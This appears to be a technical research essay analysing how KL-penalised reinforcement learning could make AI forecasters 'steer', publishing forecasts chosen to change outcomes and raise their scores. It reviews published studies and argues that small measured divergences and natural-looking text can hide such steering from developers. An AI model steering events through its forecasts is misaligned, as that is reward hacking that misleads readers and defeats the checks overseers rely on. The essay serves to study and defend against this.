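Steering can become common even if each exact steering answer has a tiny reference probability. If 10,000 wordings each have a reference probability of 1 in 100 million and all earn the same reward, the formula multiplies each probability by the same factor, so together they behave like a single answer with the same reward and a reference probability of 1 in 10,000.

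When the gains differ, the strongest steering forecasts come to make up most of the steering. Suppose 1 forecast in 100 initially steers weakly, for a gain of 0.0025, and 1 in 10,000 steers strongly, for a gain of 0.16. After training with β = 0.02, 0.9 per cent of forecasts steer weakly and 23 per cent steer strongly.

A steering forecast that scores badly becomes rarer. In the previous section's bank example, the mistaken forecast of 40 per cent earned about 0.097 less than an honest one. At β = 0.02, its odds fall to about a 130th of their original value. Reinforcement learning would remove much of the steering that comes from error, so the total rate of steering could fall during training even as steering that scores well becomes more common.

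An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, because giving it any probability would make the penalty infinite. Language models normally give every token some probability, however small, so exact zeros come mostly from the software around the model. For example, if a program accepts only a number, the model can't add persuasive reasons to it. A tiny but nonzero probability can grow, but an answer that starts at 1 in 10^40 is still negligible after being multiplied by 8 × 10^13, and in practice training would never sample it.

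### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Bayes's rule updates the odds between two hypotheses by multiplying the prior odds by how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(reward/β) takes the place of the probability of the evidence.

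Korbak and colleagues' derivation treats "this answer is optimal" as an observation with probability exp(reward). Rewards therefore can't be positive, since a probability can't exceed 1, and the Brier reward meets this condition. Their proof sets β to 1, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version that keeps β explicit. At β = 0.02, the probability of being optimal is about 4 in a million for the honest forecast in the example and about 1 in 90 for the steering forecast. The steering forecast is favored by the same factor of 3,000 as before. Halving β squares that factor, which has the same effect as adding a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength.

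Without the KL penalty, the best solution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or splits it among several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if training explored every possible answer and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the model keeps its fluency and some of its variety. Steering forecasts with equal rewards also keep their relative probabilities, so after training they would read much like the ones the reference policy already wrote, and a reviewer looking for strange text would find little.

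In training, "evidence" means evidence about which answers score well, and an answer can score well because its publication changed the bank's prospects. The word can therefore mislead, since in ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence about a bank should move a forecaster toward the truth about the bank.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The developer may define a bad target, or the training method may fail to reach a good one. In the example with the gain of 0.16 and a small β, the target consists largely of steering forecasts, so a better training method would produce more of them.

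Hubinger and colleagues apply the same reading to predictive models. The lighter the penalty, the more drastic the update from the pretrained model. The reading doesn't determine which β to use, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little help with such choices.

### Collapse onto a few answers

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) draw a much less reassuring conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the usual settings favour a narrow range of answers even if training works perfectly. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two answers more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, even if the reference policy gave both the same probability. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the one most likely under the reference policy stays the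 most likely, and lowering β doesn't make the rarer ones more likely relative to it.

They checked the formula in a simulation with two good answers. The rarer answer scored 1.0. The more common one, which the reference policy gave about 6.7 times as often, scored 0.75. The formula predicts equal shares at β = 0.132. Consistent with this, the more common answer led at β = 0.15 and the rarer one led at β = 0.10.

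GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. They tried several values of β, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. Under the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original ratio. Unless the model almost never wrote 2 to begin with, training narrowed its answers further than the objective required.

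*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that every answer keeps some probability if it had some under the reference policy. Both conclusions follow from the same formula because they define collapse differently. With a prior rate of 1 in 10,000 and β = 0.005, honest forecasts in the example keep a probability of about 1 in 8 billion, so the newspaper's readers would almost never see one.

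At β = 0.005, the weak effect changes the odds of steering by a factor of only 1.65, so the model doesn't collapse onto steering. With the strong effect, its forecasts would still vary. If the event's probability stays at 0.9, a report of 0.85 scores only 0.0025 less than a report of 0.9, so its odds relative to the 0.9 report also fall by a factor of only 1.65. The model could therefore collapse onto steering while still producing a range of probabilities and reasons, so this variety would be poor evidence that it had stayed honest.

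*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward, a pressure that the KL penalty opposes but does not remove. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing that outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the original rewards. Adding 1 to the Brier reward makes it positive. If honest and steering forecasts are the two outcomes, their rewards are then 0.75 and 0.91, so 55 per cent of forecasts would steer after training even if only one in a million did before.

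GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different remedy, which raises the rewards of rare good answers until every answer that scores above a chosen threshold is equally probable. Their models then gave more varied answers without becoming less accurate. In a forecaster, however, this method would remove the small protection that comes from steering forecasts being rare. A steering forecast that scored above the threshold and appeared in the sample would have the same target probability as the most common honest one.

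### Rewards that are either 1 or 0

Many reasoning models learn from a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the consequences when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy is right with probability A, the best solution is right with probability

A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

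The steering example fits this formula if "right" stands for "steers" and 0.16/β replaces 1/β, because its forecasts have only two average rewards.

Dymetman also calculates that a model's divergence from the reference policy rises toward −ln A as its share of right answers approaches 100 per cent, where A is the reference policy's probability of a right answer. The divergence never exceeds −ln A if the model keeps the reference policy's ratios among the right answers. Because −ln A grows slowly as A shrinks, rarity gives little protection. Switching entirely to a kind of forecast that began at one in a million produces a divergence of 13.8. At β = 0.005 the penalty is 0.069, less than half of the gain of 0.16.

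The same β can therefore have very different effects on different questions. To be right 90 per cent of the time, a model that starts at 10 per cent needs a β of 0.23, while one that starts at 50 per cent needs a β of 0.45. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired rate and calculating β from it. A developer could calculate β from a maximum rate of steering in the same way, but would have to know the prior rate of steering and how much steering raises the reward.

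As β approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all the wrong answers removed and the ratios among the right ones unchanged. A real model may be unable to represent that solution. Dymetman illustrated this with a toy model that generates three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and is rewarded when the first and last match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify. The model's last digit could depend only on the middle one, so it couldn't match the filtered model exactly.

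The toy model gave 97 per cent of its probability to 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97 per cent to 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model would have given about half to the other six qualifying sequences. Even a version that could represent the filtered model collapsed toward one answer at small β because of the steep early gains. Starting it from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced this collapse.

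These models are tiny, but their results give some reason to doubt that a forecaster would keep its nine-to-one preference for alarm over calm. It might end up steering only toward alarm, or only on the kinds of question where steering was easiest to learn. The total rate of steering could also differ from the table's figure if the model can't steer more on some questions without steering more on others.

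### When the training method uses a different penalty

The formula describes the objective as written, but popular training methods don't follow it exactly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others in its group, often takes its rollouts from a slightly older copy of the model. To use these rollouts to estimate the current model's divergence, a program has to weight each token by how much more or less likely it has become. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO omits this weight from its penalty. So, in general, its updates don't push the model toward the best solution for the stated objective.

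The direction of the divergence matters far more for rare answers. The penalty above averages over the trained model's answers. A program can instead average over the reference policy's answers, which gives the forward divergence KL(π₀, π). GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated this version by accident. They show that its best solution is

π(y) = β × π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number just above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

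In the steering example, with a prior rate of 1 in 10,000, this formula implies that 37 per cent of forecasts steer at β = 0.1, compared with 0.05 per cent under the usual penalty. At β = 0.02, the share is 87 per cent instead of 23. It reaches half at β = 0.08, and at almost exactly the same β if the prior rate is one in a million. A low prior rate no longer protects against steering, because the forward penalty mainly penalises the model for rarely giving answers that the reference policy gives often, and adds almost nothing when the model favours an answer that the reference policy hardly ever gives. A weak effect is still safer, since steering with a gain of 0.0025 reaches half of forecasts only when β falls to about 0.00125.

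### The cost of a strong penalty

With the usual KL penalty, a developer could limit strong steering by raising β. If the prior rate is 1 in 10,000, a β of about 0.035 keeps strong steering to 1 per cent of forecasts. The same β also limits how much the model improves by forecasting more accurately without steering. Suppose half of the reference policy's forecasts are accurate and the other half are wrong by 10 percentage points. Correcting one of these errors improves the score by 0.01, so at β = 0.035 the accurate share rises only from 50 to 57 per cent. At β = 0.005 it rises to 88 per cent, but almost every forecast on a question that allows strong steering would then steer.

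Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a weak penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found that lowering β improved results on mathematics problems and made training more stable. The reference policy was a copy of the starting model, sharpened to favour its most likely answers even more strongly, so the finding applies only indirectly to an ordinary reference policy. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now leave out the penalty.

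No value of β would hold back steering without also holding back the correction of honest errors. Correcting an honest error of 40 percentage points raises the score as much as strong steering does, so the formula multiplies the odds of both by the same factor at every β.

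## How close do trained forecasters stay to their reference model, and what does closeness guarantee?

Developers who publish a forecaster's KL coefficient (β) set it to a small value or zero. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a reasoning model on Polymarket questions with an initial β of 0.005. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used the same value for their model OpenForecaster. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, set β to 0 for a forecaster that searches for its own evidence, but kept 0.005 when they reproduced OpenForecaster for comparison.

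Three other recipes give no value. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained three small models on questions about the next day. Thinking Machines and Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, rewarded models for matching Polymarket's prices.

| Recipe | Starting model | Reference policy | β | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
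| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Current model, reset at each outer iteration | 0.005 at the start | Brier, with penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, and an optional bonus for explanation quality |
| Chandak and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | Not stated | 0.005 | Brier for yes-or-no questions, Brier plus accuracy for open-ended ones, format penalty |
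| OpenForecaster, reproduced by Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | Frozen starting model | 0.005 | Brier plus accuracy, format penalty |
| AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | None | 0 | Brier, with penalties for malformed answers and tool calls |
| Han and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Not stated | Not stated | Brier |
| Thinking Machines and Mantic | gpt-oss-120b | Not stated | Not stated | Brier |
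| Levy, main experiment | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Not stated | Not stated | Closeness to the market price, with a floor of −5, plus a format reward |

At β = 0.005, the optimal policy would steer in nearly every forecast if steering raised the reward by 0.16, but would steer only slightly more often than the reference model if it raised the reward by 0.0025. Most of these training recipes couldn't reward influence, however, because they used questions that had already resolved or, in Levy's main experiment, prices collected before the model answered. FutureWorld's forecasts are made before the events, but they could steer those events only if people read them.

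The same β restrains a model less when the reward has a wider range. For an open-ended question such as who will become prime minister, OpenForecaster names one answer and gives its probability. A correct answer earns one point in addition to the Brier term. If publishing the forecast raised that answer's chance from 50 to 90 per cent, and the model reported the true chance in each case, its average reward would rise from 0.75 to 1.71. That gain of 0.96 is six times the gain under the plain Brier reward, so a β of 0.005 restrains the model only as much as a β of about 0.0008 would under the plain reward.

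Turtel and colleagues' optional bonus could teach a model to persuade even if it trains only on questions that resolved long ago. To keep the text intelligible, an automatic scorer rates the model's explanation, and a better rating can add to the reward. But if the scorer rated a more persuasive style 0.05 points higher, the best solution at β = 0.005 would multiply the odds of that style by about 22,000 relative to the reference model. The model could then write persuasive forecasts once it had readers, even though no forecast had influenced an event during training.

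### A reference that moves

Turtel and colleagues divide training into outer iterations and reset the reference to the current model at the start of each. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves within an iteration, but not how far it moves in total.

Suppose each iteration reaches its best solution on the same questions. The first multiplies every answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β), and the result becomes the new reference. The second iteration multiplies by the same factor again. After k iterations,

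π_k(y) = π₀(y) × exp(k × reward(y) / β) / Z

This is the best solution for a single iteration with β divided by k. The weak steering from the previous section gains 0.0025 and begins at 1 forecast in 10,000. With a fixed reference and β = 0.005, its rate rises only to 1.65 in 10,000. With 20 resets, the rate rises to 69 per cent, so resets remove a fixed reference's protection against weak effects.

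This calculation exaggerates the speed of the drift, because real iterations stop well short of their best solution and Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once. But the penalty has no effect on the first update after a reset, when the two models are identical and the penalty for a tiny move away is almost zero. It would therefore have no effect in an iteration with only one update.

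Ma, Pu and colleagues observed a similar drift when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming (*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, 2026). With a KL penalty toward a fixed model, both the divergence from the starting model and the reward soon levelled off. When the reference moved with the model, both kept rising. With no constraint, the reward eventually collapsed. The moving reference was the original model's corrected version of each answer, not a periodic copy of the model being trained, so the experiment doesn't test resets directly.

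Even with the penalty for drifting from the reference model, Turtel and colleagues' model sometimes switched between Chinese and English mid-sentence or dropped parts of words, so they added the penalties for gibberish and foreign text. The drift penalty, with a β of 0.005 and resets, did not keep the writing normal, so it probably did not preserve subtler habits either.

### What the reference has already learned

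All of these recipes start from models already trained beyond pretraining to follow instructions or to reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, is a pretrained Qwen model further trained on 800,000 samples from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The prior rate in the formula is therefore the rate after all that training, so it cannot be found by counting polling memos in the pretraining text.

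Post-training could have lowered or raised the rate of steering. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on cheating, realistic post-training nearly eliminated the most blatant kind. If it did the same to steering, a penalty for moving away from the post-trained model would help preserve the improvement, but the penalty would also preserve any habit of writing confident, persuasive reports that post-training had taught. With Turtel and colleagues' resets, whatever the model learns during forecasting practice also becomes part of the reference.

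### Staying close without a penalty

AlphaBet has no KL penalty, but other parts of its training, including clipping, slow the model's movement. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the rollout. Once a token in a well-rewarded rollout has become 28 per cent more likely, the objective stops rewarding any further increase on that batch. For a token in a badly rewarded rollout, the limit is a 20 per cent fall.

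Clipping limits how fast a model moves away from its reference model more than how far it can move. Suppose a steering forecast depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If every batch raised that probability by the full 28 per cent, it would pass one half after 35 batches. OpenForecaster, which has the same limits, trained for about 1,300 steps. AlphaBet's program makes two updates from each collection of rollouts, and clipping can't affect the first because no probability has changed yet. Turtel and colleagues include no clipping in the objective they give for ReMax, their most accurate method.

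The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters, is also small. AlphaBet and FutureWorld use one millionth, and Turtel and colleagues use one or two millionths. But many small adjustments in the same direction can add up to a large change.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning itself tends to keep a model close to the original. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning in language models and robot-control models. When the two methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. How much a model forgot depended on its KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

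Shenfeld and colleagues argue that when many policies solve a task, on-policy training tends toward those closest to the original model. On-policy training uses the model's own current answers and mostly shifts probability among them, whereas training on supervised examples can move the model much further from the original.

The tendency to settle on solutions near the reference model would favour honest improvement over steering if both scored equally well. A model whose forecasts are accurate half the time can become accurate all the time at a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. Switching entirely to a kind of forecast that began at 1 in 10,000 takes a divergence of 9.2. But this tendency applies only among policies that score equally well, so it offers no assurance where steering scores better. A model could also stay closer to its reference than supervised fine-tuning would leave it and still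 have moved a long way.

### What a small divergence guarantees

The measured divergence between a trained forecaster and its reference model limits how often the forecaster can steer. If every answer either steers or doesn't, the divergence between the two models' steering rates can't exceed the divergence between their full answer distributions. If the reference model steers in 1 of 10,000 forecasts, a total divergence of 0.05 per forecast allows the trained model to steer in at most about 1.3 per cent of forecasts. A divergence of 1 raises that limit to about 16 per cent.

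These ceilings apply to the average divergence over all questions, which can be small even when the model has changed a lot on a few of them. Suppose 1 per cent of the questions are about fragile banks, and the model comes to steer on all of them but changes nothing else. The divergence is 9.2 on the bank questions and zero on the rest, so the average is 0.09. A developer who saw only the average might reasonably conclude that the model had hardly changed.

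Developers often track the divergence per token, which makes the change look even smaller. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a rollout of 1,000 tokens, at which point 16 per cent of forecasts could steer. Over 8,000 tokens, close to OpenForecaster's maximum, it adds up to 8, which would allow about 90 per cent of forecasts to steer.

A few tokens could account for all of a trained forecaster's divergence from its reference model. Once the forecaster has written "If depositors see this", each later token of a steering forecast may be about as probable as it would have been in the reference model after the same opening. The average divergence per token is then small, because it includes thousands of tokens on which the two models barely differ.

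Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, found such decisive tokens in a much simpler task. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers step by step, then used reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer than it had seen. A few tokens, at the steps where the model handled the extra digits, determined whether the final answer was right. With an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level.

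In that experiment, the penalty held back a change at a few important tokens, even though they were a small part of the text. Vassoyan and colleagues regarded this as a fault because the change was an improvement. When they reduced the penalty wherever the original model had been uncertain, the new model learned the longer sums much better. A forecaster is likely to be uncertain about the digits of its final probability, so the same adjustment would weaken the penalty on the tokens that state the forecast. It would weaken the penalty less where the reference model assigned a high probability to something other than a steering phrase.

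### When the reference imitates people the developer trusts

A policy can be very close to its reference and still be far from the people the reference imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that, unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence can be infinite between two policies that are both close to a third. Suppose careful human forecasters never choose a number for its effect. A model that has seen only some of their forecasts can't be certain of this, so it gives such a choice a probability of 1 in 1,000. The humans' divergence from the model is only about 0.001. If a newly trained forecaster also makes such a choice once in 1,000 forecasts, its divergence from the model can be zero, but its divergence from the humans is infinite because it does something they never do.

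Reinforcement learning can then make the unlikely choice common. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is hardest to prevent in unfamiliar situations, where a good imitator has to be uncertain about what the humans would do. They prove a version of this claim for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the humans' behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

For each hypothesis, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some new event, such as the first bank run after a published AI forecast, and predicts reward-seeking afterwards. Evidence from before the event therefore can't favour the original hypothesis over the alternative. The only thing that counts against the alternative is the extra length of its program, which has to describe the event, the reward and a way of searching for high-scoring actions.

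Suppose this takes 200 extra bits. An agent that starts seeking reward after the event then diverges from the imitator by at most about 139 nats, however long it continues. At β = 0.005, the total penalty is at most about 0.69, which is less than the gain from five strong steering forecasts.

More training data helps very little, because it only raises the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

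The theorem assumes an agent with a single unbroken history, so that earlier reward-seeking raises the probability the imitator assigns to more of it. Most forecasting models start each question afresh, so they would incur the penalty again each time, and a penalty of 0.69 per forecast would outweigh a gain of 0.16. A forecaster with a lasting memory would be closer to the theorem's agent. One version of AlphaBet moves slightly in that direction by keeping a notebook between forecasts of the same event.

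To test the argument in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. Mixtral rarely gave simple behaviours a very low probability, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. The experiment supports the claim that a penalty for diverging from an imitator of humans still allows behaviour the humans would avoid. It doesn't establish that the strategies with the highest rewards are simple, which the theorem also requires.

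Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes such an imitator. It keeps every sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the human for help with the remaining probability.

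Suppose one plausible hypothesis assigns steering a probability of 1 in 100 and another assigns it zero. An ordinary imitator would average the two, but the cautious imitator would assign steering zero. Any steering would then make the KL penalty infinite, even with a small β. But people would have to answer many of the unfamiliar questions themselves. Cohen and colleagues note that nobody can run the ideal version and that they lack the tools to test their proposal.

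They don't blame the KL divergence itself, since other measures can be worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of answers. A limit of 0.01 on that distance would allow 1 per cent of forecasts to be ones the reference never produces.

### Rewards with extreme values

A better-known result against KL penalties applies less directly to forecasting. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the danger comes from rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The paper proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

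A trained model can raise its average reward while staying very close to the reference if the reference gives enormous rewards a tiny probability. Suppose the reference produces an answer worth 1,000 points once in a million times. A trained model that produces it once in 1,000 times gains about one point of average reward, at a divergence of 0.006. Suppose the reference also produces an answer worth a million points once in a trillion times. A model that produces that answer once in a million times also gains about one point, at a divergence of only 0.00001. With still larger rewards, the divergence needed for the same gain shrinks toward zero.

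The Brier reward lies between −1 and 0, so one forecast can score at most one point more than another. If each steering forecast gains 0.16, a model has to steer half the time to raise its average reward by 0.08. If steering was rare at first, this requires a substantial divergence from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe.

Their reassuring result doesn't carry over to forecasters either. They prove that a KL penalty can lead to good outcomes if the answer's true value has no upper limit and the reward's errors have light tails and are unrelated to that value. But a forecast's accuracy has an upper limit. Steering also makes the errors related to the true value, because the forecast scores well through influence the developer doesn't want.

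The logarithmic score has no lower limit, but it can't exceed zero, the score for a perfect forecast, so it can't provide the very large rewards the theorem requires. Thinking Machines and Mantic still found training more stable with the Brier reward. Trading profit is more worrying as a reward, because one successful trade can earn as much as thousands of ordinary ones. If a developer rewarded a forecaster with its profits, rare forecasts that moved a market could raise the average reward while the model stayed very close to its reference.

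### A reference trained to ignore its audience

The best policy under the penalty depends on the reference policy, which doesn't have to be the model that training starts from. A developer could fine-tune a separate copy on forecasts written without regard to their effect, such as tournament entries that stayed sealed until the event resolved. The penalty could then measure divergence from that copy. Nobody seems to have tested how this affects steering.

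The sealed forecasts used as examples would need careful checking, because a few campaign forecasts among them could teach the reference model to steer. In Baines and colleagues' trading game, changing 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples was enough to reverse a model's usual choice. Sealed forecasts can also be wrong in ways that would steer readers if published, so the method addresses deliberate steering better than accidental steering.

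Even with a reference model that rarely steers, preventing strong steering would take a stronger penalty than the published recipes use. At β = 0.005, cutting the prior rate of steering from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would barely reduce strong steering. Weak steering would remain rare as long as the developer kept the reference fixed.

The argument by Cohen and colleagues also applies here. Sealed entries show what forecasters do when nobody is reading, so a reference model that copies them may give uncertain predictions of what they would do in public. One possible fix is to tell the reference model that its answer will stay private, even when the trained model has information that its own will be public. The penalty would then discourage any change made because of the audience, including honest ones. In the earlier election example, the pollster expects 58 per cent if her forecast stays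 private but has to publish 55 to be right. This penalty would push her forecast back toward 58.

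## How rare can a steering forecast be before training misses it?

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty describes the result of training until the objective can't improve any further. A real run stops after a limited number of rollouts, and it can directly reward only the kinds of answer that appear in them. Suppose strong steering has a prior rate of one in a million and β is 0.005. The best policy steers in nearly every forecast, but a run of 40,000 rollouts has only a 4 per cent chance of containing even one steering forecast.

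### Keys, hammers and locked chests

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a rare action must succeed before training picks it up, using small language models that play text puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to get past an obstacle, such as a locked chest, and has two tools to choose from. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In 5 per cent of puzzles, the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key produces the same message in both cases.

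By Bayes's rule, the chance that the lock has changed is 21 per cent after the key fails once and 57 per cent after it fails twice. With one attempt left after two failures, the hammer wins 57 per cent of the time and the key only 34 per cent (0.43 × 0.8). The best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

The researchers trained their models from scratch on 9 million games played by a program, which let them control how often the text showed the switch. In some games the program switched tools in time to help. In the rest it kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late. By changing the mix of games, the researchers varied how often the program made the timely switch, from once in every 23 decisions that followed two failures to once in every 23,000. The models learned to switch about as often as the program did.

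Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for escaping in time and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. A standard run had 102,400 attempts. Nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch when the text showed the switch in one decision in 23, but none of 90 runs did when the text showed it in at most one decision in 232. In those 90 runs, the small probability that the model had given the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and so kept earning reward.

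The model usually learned to switch tools either for every kind of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs across all levels of rarity, it learned to switch for none of the nine kinds tested in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after failures.

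### Thirty-five successful groups

Whether the model learned the habit in a given run depended on how many groups contained a success. The training method scores each attempt by its reward minus the average reward of its group. If all the attempts in a group fail or all succeed, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. On a chest with a changed lock, training on a group reinforces using the hammer only if at least one attempt uses it and wins.

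Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore calculated, before training, how many such groups each run should expect. If a single attempt at a puzzle has a probability q of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the model had a 10% chance of learning to switch when a run had about 10 expected successful groups, a 50% chance at about 35, and a 90% chance at about 80.

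The number of attempts was a much worse predictor of whether the model learned the switch. In runs with groups of 256, the model made the same 102,400 attempts as in the others, but on only 400 puzzles. About 20 of those had a changed lock, so at most about 20 groups could succeed, however often the model tried the hammer. The model learned the switch in one of these ten runs, but in all ten when the researchers gave it the same 400 puzzles eight times each.

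None of the 90 runs had learned the switch that the text showed in one decision in 232, but 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as many attempts, almost exactly as the count predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a run would need about 40 times the standard number of attempts to have an even chance of learning it. An unsuccessful run gave little protection against learning the switch later, since 21 of 30 such runs learned it when the researchers continued training.

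A strong KL penalty delayed learning but didn't prevent it. With β = 1, far above the values forecasters use, a run needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn a switch. A run counted as having learned a switch if the switch's probability rose by more than five percentage points, so this result shows whether the habit starts to spread but doesn't measure how far it spreads.

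### The count for a forecaster

The same calculation gives a rough idea of when training might pick up steering. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 questions with a group of four rollouts for each, and one rollout in 1,000 steers on questions whose outcomes readers can influence. The chance that a group on such a question contains a steering forecast is 1 − 0.999^4, or about 0.4 per cent. The run would therefore have on average about 40 groups with a steering forecast if readers can influence every question, and 0.4 if they can influence one in a hundred.

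The table repeats the calculation for other prior rates. Each percentage is the chance of learning for that many successful groups in the puzzle world, according to Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' fitted curve.

| Prior rate on questions readers can influence | Readers can influence every question | Readers can influence one question in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 394 groups (nearly 100%) | 3.9 groups (2.5%) |
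| 1 in 1,000 | 40 groups (56%) | 0.4 groups (0.1%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 groups (2.5%) | 0.04 groups (under 0.01%) |

Most published forecasting recipes train on questions that had already resolved. A forecast can't change those outcomes, so there is no successful steering for training to reward, whatever the prior rate of steering forecasts. A model could learn to steer from these questions only by another route, such as generalisation.

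Rarity matters far more here than in the formula for the best policy, which uses only the logarithm of the prior rate. Cutting the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the number of successful groups by a factor of almost a hundred. Documents about cheating produced a fourfold increase in Haiku's rarest cheat, and a similar increase in a rare kind of steering would roughly quadruple the number of successful groups. In the middle row of the table, a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 would leave about 10 successful groups and reduce the odds from 56 per cent to about 10 per cent.

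The average rate of steering before training does not determine how many groups will contain a steering forecast. Suppose the model steers in one rollout in ten on 1 per cent of questions and never on the rest, which again averages one in 1,000. With 10,000 questions and four rollouts each, about 34 groups contain a steering forecast. With 1,000 questions and 40 rollouts each, only about ten do, although the total number of rollouts is the same. A developer who wanted to keep steering from spreading would prefer the second design, though it gives the model fewer questions from which to learn honest forecasting.

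Training on live questions could accumulate successes over time. If a company added 10,000 new questions a month and readers could influence one in a hundred, producing 35 groups with a steering forecast would take more than seven years at a prior rate of one in 1,000, or about nine months at one in 100. These figures assume the rate stays constant, but it could fall while successes were still too few, as the use of the hammer did.

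In the puzzle world, repetition was an easy way to get more successful groups, because the model could face the same locked chest again. But once a bank has survived or failed in a particular month, another forecast about that month can't influence the outcome. Recurring questions, such as whether a share will rise tomorrow, are more like repeated puzzles, especially if the same traders read every forecast.

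### Noisy outcomes and partial credit

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues stress that the threshold of 35 comes from one artificial world and one training recipe. Forecasting also differs from that setup in ways that affect what a model learns from a success.

The hammer opens a chest when the lock has changed and otherwise does nothing, so a win is clear evidence that switching to it was right. A confident forecast, however, can score well by luck, without influencing anybody. If an event has a 50 per cent chance and a model forecasts 90 per cent, with no effect on the outcome, it still beats an honest forecast of 50 per cent half the time. We therefore can't tell luck from steering by a single good score.

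Real steering also fails sometimes. In the earlier example of strong steering, a forecast of 90 per cent scores −0.01 nine times in ten and −0.81 one time in ten. Its average score is 0.16 better than that of an honest forecast of 50 per cent. If each forecast had its own outcome, about nine steering forecasts would be enough to make this advantage twice the standard error, the typical random error in an average.

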